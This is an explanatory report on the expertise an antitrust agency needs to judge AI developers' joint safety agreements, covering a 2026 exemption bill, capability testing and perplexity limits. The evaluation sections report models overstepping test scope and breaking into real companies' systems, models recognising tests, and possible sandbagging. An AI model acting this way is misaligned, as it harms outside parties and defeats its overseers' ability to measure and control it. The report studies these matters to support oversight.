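# Technical expertise and staffing an agency needs to review AI safety agreements

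## What an agency must decide when AI developers agree on safety measures

Competition (antitrust) law limits what rival companies may agree with one another. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI sell competing chatbots to the same customers. In 2026, several frontier developers also called for cooperation on the dangers of AI. They could tell each other about risks they discover, test each other's models, or hold back a release together. A safety agreement is an agreement between competing developers with the stated aim of reducing a danger from AI.

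A safety agreement can look much like a cartel on paper, so an agency has to tell them apart. In the United States, this would be the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of competition law. The reviewing agency would have to judge a claim about machine learning as well as the usual claims about markets. The United Kingdom and the European Union also ban cartels, and their authorities would have to judge both kinds of claims too.

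### Why a joint delay looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would outlaw a good deal of ordinary commerce, so courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which means they study the market and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without considering any justification. These include price-fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to supply less, or to supply later, than each would alone.

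Under the harsher rule, courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without further inquiry, because such agreements are so likely to harm competition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites the Supreme Court's explanation of this reasoning in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*. If several developers promise each other to keep a dangerous model off the market for two months, they have agreed that customers will get the product later than competition would have delivered it. That is a limit on output in form, even if the motive is good. The agreement may also fail under the rule of reason, since the Supreme Court refused in *Professional Engineers* to accept that competition itself was a danger to public safety.

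Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides on its own to hold back a model faces little legal risk, and the risk of a coordinated pause depends on its details. Felstead works through a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer, and then the others, stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the problem. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, but developers that sign a contract with each other risk per se treatment. In an intermediate version, each developer signs separately with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market. A pause would need commitment, notification, verification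 and penalties for defectors to work, and a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an agreement existed.

Private plaintiffs who win such a case can claim treble damages, three times their loss, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies don't object. Congress can pass an antitrust exemption, which shields specified conduct from competition law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act comes close to one. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, a letter on how the Department would apply the law to a particular plan.

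### From shared findings to a joint delay

Safety agreements differ greatly in how much a reviewer has to know. Agreements to share findings require the least expertise. A developer might warn its rivals about a security flaw, or about accounts that are extracting its model's answers to train a copy, a practice known as distillation. The useful facts about distillation include account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour, which bear little resemblance to pricing information. The reviewer's main job is to check that the warning does not also disclose competitively sensitive information, such as prices, costs or release dates. Competition lawyers do this routinely, but they would need technical help in some cases. For example, news that an unreleased model has become very good at finding software flaws is a safety warning, but it also reveals information about a rival's next product.

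Joint testing is harder. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran evaluations on each other's models, but only on models already on sale. Felstead suggests this may be because testing unreleased models would have drawn the regulators' attention. Testing before release does more for safety but also reveals more to a competitor. A reviewer therefore has to understand how much access a capability evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do) requires, for how long, and whether an outside tester could run it instead of a competitor.

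Common standards raise a different worry, which is that they can limit competition. Suppose the large developers agree that nobody should release a model without passing certain tests. This is good if the tests track danger, but if they mostly track a company's budget, the standard keeps small competitors out. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, one antitrust specialist points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety. To catch this, a reviewer must be able to tell which parts of a test are necessary, and that takes someone who has built such tests.

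To review coordinated delays and caps, such as a shared limit on the size of training runs, an agency needs all of this knowledge plus a forecast. The reviewer has to estimate what would happen with and without the agreement, and what everyone outside it would do in the meantime.

In a hypothetical case, four frontier developers agree to hold back for 60 days any model that scores above a set threshold on a cyber-attack test. They say the delay gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can use the model. Such a delay is among the easiest to defend because it is short, tied to a measured ability, and limited to one danger, but it is also an agreement among competitors on when not to sell their best products.

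### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information on cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The new bill goes further and would exempt from antitrust law the exchange of information and assistance about AI risks, including staff, data and hardware, as well as agreements to delay or limit AI.

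Both exemptions depend on a list of six "covered" risks. Each calls for a different kind of knowledge.

| Covered risk, in short | What a reviewer would need to judge |
|---|---|
| A hostile state (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, distils, develops or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | What that state's developers can do already, much of it known only from intelligence |
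| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | How much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or operators lose control of it, with a significant impact on security or public health | How such systems fail, and whether the model could plausibly cause it |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down | Whether evasive behaviour in a test would also occur in real use |
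| AI improves AI autonomously, with a substantial risk of any of the dangers above | How much research a model can do without people |
| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits a hostile state | How good the developer's security is |

The 60-day agreement would fall under the category of offensive cyber weapons. The key word is "substantially". A model can score well on a test made of known exercises yet give a competent criminal very little help. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a high score means real help has to take the developers' word for it.

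Companies that only share information don't have to notify anyone. Companies that want to coordinate a delay must first send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General, who heads the Antitrust Division, stating the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The Division does not have to approve the agreement, so the four developers could begin holding back models the same day they file, and the review would take place while the restriction was already in force. The exemption is also broad, covering limits on training, development, release, and even testing and evaluation. A notice of an agreement to test less would be unusual, and someone would have to work out whether less testing could improve safety.

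**Exclusive purpose.** The companies' purpose must be exclusively to address a covered risk, though the definition allows "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action to serve anything else. Reviewers can't determine purpose from the text of a contract, so they have to infer it from how well the measure fits the danger. The chosen score supports the developers if it marks the point at which the model starts to break into well-defended networks, but not if it happens to catch every model due out in the spring, when one of the four developers is running late. Reviewers also need to ask why the developers chose 60 days when repairs to important software might take 20 or 200. These questions need a machine-learning specialist and an economist working together.

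The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies have to raise it in court and prove, on a balance of probabilities, that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the exemption requires. The government still needs technical experts, because the developers own the models, ran the tests and employ many of the people who understand the results. Their evidence will look strong unless someone on the government's side knows what is missing from it.

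**Limits on sharing.** A company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" against other uses. A reviewer would check whether a rival's test results can reach the people who plan products. The bill also states that the exemption for sharing does not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts or the exchange of price and cost information. It has no such statement for the exemption for delays, which is odd because delays are more dangerous to competition than sharing. The agency would have to use the purpose test to reject a delay that quietly divided a market.

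**Injunctions.** The Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption does not prevent this if the companies fail to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The second condition is the most technically demanding part of the bill. The government bears the burden of proof, and it must prove a claim about risk rather than competition.

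The 60-day agreement shows how hard the agency's decision could be. According to figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, openly downloadable models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months in mid-2026. Sixty days is between a quarter and a half of that gap. If foreign developers advance on their own during the delay, defenders have less time with the better model before attackers get a comparable one. If foreign developers depend on distillation, a later release delays their access to the material they need, and the gap may hold or even grow. Whether the delay helps or harms defenders therefore depends on facts about Chinese laboratories that an antitrust lawyer has no reason to know.

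An earlier version of the exemption, which Representative Latta offered in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, would have required more economic analysis. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have required developers to send their notice to the FTC as well, and would have let either agency seek an injunction if it found that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July text contains neither provision. Once the developers have proved their purpose, serious harm to customers is no longer a ground for stopping them. Economic evidence still matters, but mainly as evidence of the developers' actual purpose.

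For all this the bill as introduced provides no staff and no money. There is no waiting period in which to study a notice, and no duty to consult anyone technical, not even the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre. (The notice itself stays secret, so outside experts could not volunteer an opinion.)

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate's Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The exemption was still being debated in mid-November, when the Chamber of Commerce published its experts' answers on whether there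 should be one.

### The calls for a slowdown and the Buist lawsuit

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and asking the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Two days later Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and an OpenAI colleague confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. On 18 September four paying subscribers sued. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products and seeks treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost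 entirely on the executives' public statements and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy" to limit the technology, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The chair of the FTC also had doubts, and a White House remark about "moat-digging" expressed an old suspicion that established companies like safety rules because newcomers cannot afford to comply. A voluntary accord followed on 29 September, but an exemption from the Sherman Act requires a statute.

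### Should there be an exemption?

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security, makes the fullest case for an antitrust exemption. Its writers support the bill, and their institute advised the sponsors. The article describes a collective-action problem in which each developer would like more time to test its models but doesn't want to lose ground by taking it. Company lawyers, unsure of the law, tell researchers not to call their counterparts at other developers. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Developers can already seek business review letters, but these often take months. Official guidance would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The article cites cybersecurity as a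 precedent, where the agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014 and Congress still found it necessary to pass an exemption the following year.

Some of this evidence is weak because it consists largely of companies and their representatives explaining why they have not done something. The writers acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. OpenAI held talks with its competitors for weeks, which does not suggest paralysis. But the lawsuit came within days of those talks becoming public in mid-September, roughly as the cautious lawyers had predicted.

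Most of the specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. American antitrust law has long disfavoured special exceptions, and several contributors think the rule of reason, with a prompt business review letter, can already handle honest cooperation. Some worry that Congress might write a rule that is outdated within a year and hard to repeal. Another would prefer direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers have shown they lack the incentive to protect the public. Most relevant to staffing, one contributor fears that agencies would start weighing lost competition against gains in safety. This contributor writes that such balancing is "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies", and that once they accept one social goal as an excuse, they will be asked to accept many others.

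The Chamber is a business lobby, and it quotes its experts without names and gives no count of their votes, so this is a set of arguments more than a poll. The arguments are still serious. Congress can address the one about remit by changing what an agency may consider. An agency would need technical expertise even if the exemption were rejected. To issue a business review letter on the 60-day agreement, it would need someone to decide whether the cyber-attack test is meaningful, just as it would to review a notice under the Act. It would need the same expertise to write guidance more specific than a statement that genuine safety cooperation is acceptable and sham cooperation is not.

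Whatever the legal route, then, a reviewer with the 60-day agreement on the desk has to find answers to these questions:

- Does the test measure what an attacker could do with the model, and does the set score mark a real step up in danger?
- Did each developer bring out its model's full ability in the test, or could one of them escape the delay by testing badly?
- What will defenders do in the 60 days that they could not do after release?
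- Would a milder measure, such as early release to trusted defenders only, achieve as much?
- Which products would have reached customers in those 60 days, and what does the wait cost them?
- Do the four learn each other's release dates or test results, and who inside each company sees them?
- Who outside the agreement could release an equally capable model in the meantime?
- Taking all of this together, does the delay lower the risk of a serious cyber-attack or raise it?

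## Machine-learning skills for testing the safety claim

Most of the questions on that list are about machine learning. A reviewer asks whether the danger is real, whether the agreed measure tracks it, whether the restraint would reduce it, and whether anyone could tell if a company cheated. It helps to take these questions in order, because there is little point in debating a threshold for a danger that doesn't exist. No single specialist is likely to be good at answering all of them. An expert in training language models may know nothing about viruses, and a good virologist may not know how to get the best work out of a model.

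### Is the danger real?

Developers usually use a capability evaluation to support a claim that a model is dangerous. The testers divide a specific danger, such as a criminal breaking into a company's network, into tasks the model could attempt. For each task, they build a practice environment, such as a simulated network with a hidden piece of data to retrieve. They give the model tools, such as a command line, and limit its time or computing power. They run each task many times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A program or an expert scores the attempts. The testers then compare the scores with what people achieve, ideally including unskilled people with and without the model's help.

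That last comparison matters most under a bill that depends on the meaning of "substantially", and it requires subject expertise. A model may answer exam questions about viruses better than a professor and still give little practical help to a novice who lacks laboratory technique. A reviewer who knows machine learning but no biology could easily mistake the exam score for a measure of the danger.

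An evaluation often gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that succeeds at a task is capable of it, unless the answer leaked, but one that fails may have done so only because the testers wrote poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. Getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time, is called elicitation, and people learn it through practice. Testers also have to switch off the safeguards that make a released model refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. After release, thousands of users may spend months finding tricks that a small test team missed in a week.

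A score of 20% reflects the model, its tools and the testers' persistence, but a reviewer with no experience of elicitation would attribute it to the model alone. Reviewers can learn more by asking for scores at several levels of effort. If the score was still rising when the testers ran out of time or money, the model's maximum score is unknown. A developer also has a reason to elicit badly if it wants to escape a restraint, and to elicit very well if it wants to justify one.

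Even with good elicitation, a limited number of failed attempts can't show that a model will always fail. Suppose a model fails all 50 of its attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.058. The test therefore can't rule out a success rate of up to about 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

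A reviewer without statistics would misread "0 out of 50" as "cannot do it". Lowering the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate to 1% takes 299 consecutive failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes almost 3,000. When every attempt fails, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If the 50 attempts were five tries at each of ten tasks, and the tries at any one task always succeed or fail together, the testers have only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is about 26%.

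The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a cyber evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5 in which UK AISI deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise, and its actions affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

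Some models can also tell when they are being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the evaluation. A reviewer who counted only the bad runs would see an improvement either way. To tell which explanation is right, testers can make the setting more realistic, search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or interfere with the internal activity that seems to represent "this is a test" and see whether the behaviour changes. None of these methods is conclusive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

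A model that recognises a test could also distort measurements of its ability by deliberately doing badly, which is known as sandbagging. A low score from a model that might be sandbagging is weak evidence of safety. More attempts don't help, because the 50-attempt calculation accounts for bad luck but not for a model that fails on purpose every time.

### Does the agreed measure track the danger?

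Even if the danger is real, the developers still have to turn it into a number that triggers the restraint, and most of the available numbers have known faults. One fault is contamination, where test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data, so the score partly measures memory. Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, reports that OpenAI put less weight on public tests for this reason when it trained GPT-4.5, and relied on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) points to a subtler version of the problem, in which models trained on different texts did better on standard tests when the words in their training text resembled the words in the test. Contamination pushes scores up, so a contaminated result is no longer a lower bound on the model's ability. The reviewer needs someone who can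 search training data for the test questions, or write new questions and see whether the score falls.

Tests also become too easy. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes how scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A threshold of 92% on such a test would be nearly useless, because a slightly better model and a vastly better one would score about the same. A reviewer without training in test design might well prefer it, because the test is famous and the threshold looks strict.

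METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to build a measure with no such ceiling, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then run a model on the tasks and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line relating task length to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

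The time horizon is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it is hard to measure for long tasks. Having people attempt such tasks is expensive, and as of January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on the choice of tasks. By March the task set was nearly too easy to measure the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If an agreement had held back every model with a horizon above 24 hours, that estimate could not have settled whether Opus 4.6 was over the limit, and its developer could have argued either way.

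The 50% success rate is also arbitrary for judging safety. An employer may need a model that succeeds nearly always, while an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success in twenty attempts. A reviewer should ask for the task length at the success rate relevant to the danger in question.

METR's longer tasks don't show how well models do at work with no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also saw little or no use in the evaluations that models designed for them. This gap matters for one of the risks in the bill, AI autonomously improving AI, because choosing what to research next takes judgment. An agreement that measured this risk by coding tasks alone would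 probably trigger too early, but it could also trigger too late if fast coding made up for poor judgment.

### Limiting models by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI developers to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each limit. Altman and Brockman prefer to set the limits using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. The post does say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

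A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared in position *i*. Suppose a model gave the tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average is 1.15, and the perplexity is the exponential of 1.15, about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity. Researchers often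 report the average itself, 1.15 here, and call it the loss.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a week before Altman and Brockman did. He argues that much of what looks like clever engineering in AI only uses an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or compress, a very large body of text. If so, how well a model predicts text is what to track. The measure is also practical. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has remained useful while many tests became obsolete. A developer can also calculate it after pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text, before anyone has taught the model to act on its own.

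Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but objects to loss as the basis for a limit. The main objection is that loss misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists several OpenAI models with their losses and their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities:

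| Model | Pretraining loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score (higher means more able) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

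Outsiders can't recompute the index behind the capability scores. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of online reference notes, Anthropic adapted a public index from the research group Epoch AI and added its own tests, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. But OpenAI's own figures support the objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no further than GPT-4's perplexity, the limit would have barely affected OpenAI's releases for most of that time. OpenAI acknowledges, though, that its test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

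Kaplan is right, then, that perplexity alone is a poor trigger for a restraint on finished models. It could still be useful as one of several triggers, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. A limit on computing power, an older proposal, has a related weakness. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Developers are learning to do more with the same computing power, so a fixed limit would gradually become less effective. A reviewer who relied on public estimates might also wrongly believe that a limit was restraining Anthropic.

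### Would the restraint reduce the danger?

A restraint can be useless even when the agreed measure tracks the danger well, for instance because progress continues by another route. Reviewers therefore need to forecast how developers would respond to the restraint. For this they need people who have trained models themselves and can guess what a research team would do if it could no longer use its preferred approach.

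Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence on how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Ivanov fitted a linear equation to data on 19 openly downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's score on Epoch's public index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The ratio is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

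Ivanov says that this transfer is far from certain. No developer in the sample was working under a limit. Under a real one, developers would move people and computing power to the unrestricted stages of training, and progress there would probably speed up, so the estimate is better read as the largest slowdown to hope for. A reviewer who simply multiplied the companies' current rate of progress by 0.52 would make the standard forecasting error of assuming that developers won't adapt.

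Kaplan fears that the adaptation itself would be dangerous. If a limit applies to pretraining only, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, adds that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can go wrong. It doesn't show how much more of it a limit would cause, and companies have strong reasons to expand it anyway. To test the objection, a reviewer would ask each developer how its computing power is divided between the two stages today, and how the plans would change under the limit. (Which developers would gain commercially from that shift is a question for an economist.)

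Lorica raises another difficulty from Kaplan's article, which is that developers could spend a pause finding better ways to train and then advance in a jump when the limit rises. Whether the pause has helped depends on what safety researchers did in the meantime, so a reviewer should ask for the research plan along with the limit. The proposal would address this in principle by letting developers cross each limit only after they meet a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, but reviewers can't assess the milestone until somebody writes it down.

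Reviewers need the same kind of reasoning for short delays. At METR's rate of doubling, the length of task that models can handle grows by almost half in 60 days. If developers outside the 60-day agreement advance at that pace, their models could improve by roughly that much while defenders repair their software. Someone with cyber expertise has to estimate how many repairs defenders could make in that time. A reviewer without this expertise might count every day of delay as a day of added safety, even if the companies responsible for the software only start work once the model is public.

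### Could anyone tell if a company cheated?

Kaplan's remaining objection is that loss is easy to manipulate. A company could raise it by changing its training method or the format of the test, without making the model less able. For example, a developer could alter a model so that, for one token in every thousand, the correct token receives a trillion times less probability than before. The loss would rise by ln(10^12)/1000, or about 0.028, which equals the whole gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 if OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms per token. The altered model would avoid one rare word and could otherwise be just as capable. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

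Perplexity can also mislead without any cheating. The model in the earlier example gave the four-token text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 0.01. Another model might split the same text into two longer tokens and give it the same total probability. Its loss per token would be 2.30 and its perplexity 10, compared with 3.2 for the first model, although both predicted the text equally well. Kaplan warns that developers' published losses are not directly comparable for reasons like this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this particular problem, but a lawyer or economist might not know that the problem exists.

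These tricks are much harder to play on someone who has the right data. Before approving a perplexity limit, a reviewer would need to request from each company:

- the probability of every token in the test text, since a strange pattern can hide in an average;
- the exact model that the company measured, with a digital fingerprint to compare with the model it later trains further and releases;
- the software that cuts text into tokens, and a chance to run the agency's own code on text that no developer has seen;
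- results per character on several kinds of text, including ordinary prose as well as computer code;
- the losses of earlier models and their capability scores after all training, including models that the company never released;
- the computing power it spends on reinforcement learning, now and under the limit;
- the monitoring results that would allow developers to move to the next limit.

Collecting all this takes security engineering as much as statistics. The agency needs to know that the tested model is the one covered by the agreement and that the logs are complete. It also has to keep the test environment closed, which even experienced testers have failed to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cyber evaluations built by an outside partner. The instructions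 described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts with internet access, and the fourth incident came to light only when staff were assembling files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. A reviewer without a security engineer would probably have accepted the first search as complete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic hadn't noticed in one of its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). A company can therefore be wrong even when it sincerely certifies that it is complying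 with an agreement.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work for Anthropic shows how experts review a safety claim. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe if it had gone unnoticed.

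Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they explained it differently, attributing the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well.

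That difference matters more to a regulator than the agreement on the rating. Each new model weakens the protection that limited ability provides, and METR's own measurements suggest that it is weakening fast. The reviewers also called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A less experienced reader would probably have been reassured by a long report with a moderate conclusion and many admitted limitations.

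A reviewer can reject an argument without declaring its conclusion false. METR (2026) did this in May when it reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development. An agency also needs to separate the question of whether a delay probably reduces the danger from whether the companies have shown that it does. Under the bill in Congress, the two findings could matter to different parts of a case.

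For the August report's section on automated research, METR had much broader access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, as of mid-July. But even with this access, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Even an agency with excellent staff should therefore expect many of their answers to be probabilities, and should decide in advance how much doubt it will accept.

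### What reviewers must do and what they can check

An agency doesn't have to repeat all of a developer's work. Finding a weakness in a test takes far less work than building the test, and METR's misalignment review needed only three named contributors and a document. But some tasks are unsafe to leave to the companies, because they know more than the agency and have an interest in the result.

| Skill | What reviewers must be able to do | What they need only be able to check |
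|---|---|---|
| Test design | Decide, before seeing the results, which result would count against the agreement | The tasks, the scoring and the measured times of human experts |
| Elicitation | Spend some days with a model, using their own prompts and tools, to see whether the score rises | The developer's full programme of tests |
| Statistics | Recalculate the uncertainty from the individual attempts | Large trend estimates, such as METR's time horizons |
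| Security engineering | Confirm that the tested model is the one the agreement covers | Audits of the company's logs, networks and access controls |
| Biology or cyber expertise | Judge whether the tested task is a real obstacle for an attacker | Laboratory studies, attack simulations and trials with novices |

Elicitation is the task a legal agency would most like to delegate, since it requires access to the model and people who are expensive to hire. It is also the task on which a few days of work are most informative. If an agency's tester can raise a developer's reported score from 20% to 35% in three days, the reviewer knows the developer's figure was too low without having to prove anything about motive. If the tester can't raise the score, that is modest evidence that the developer tried properly.

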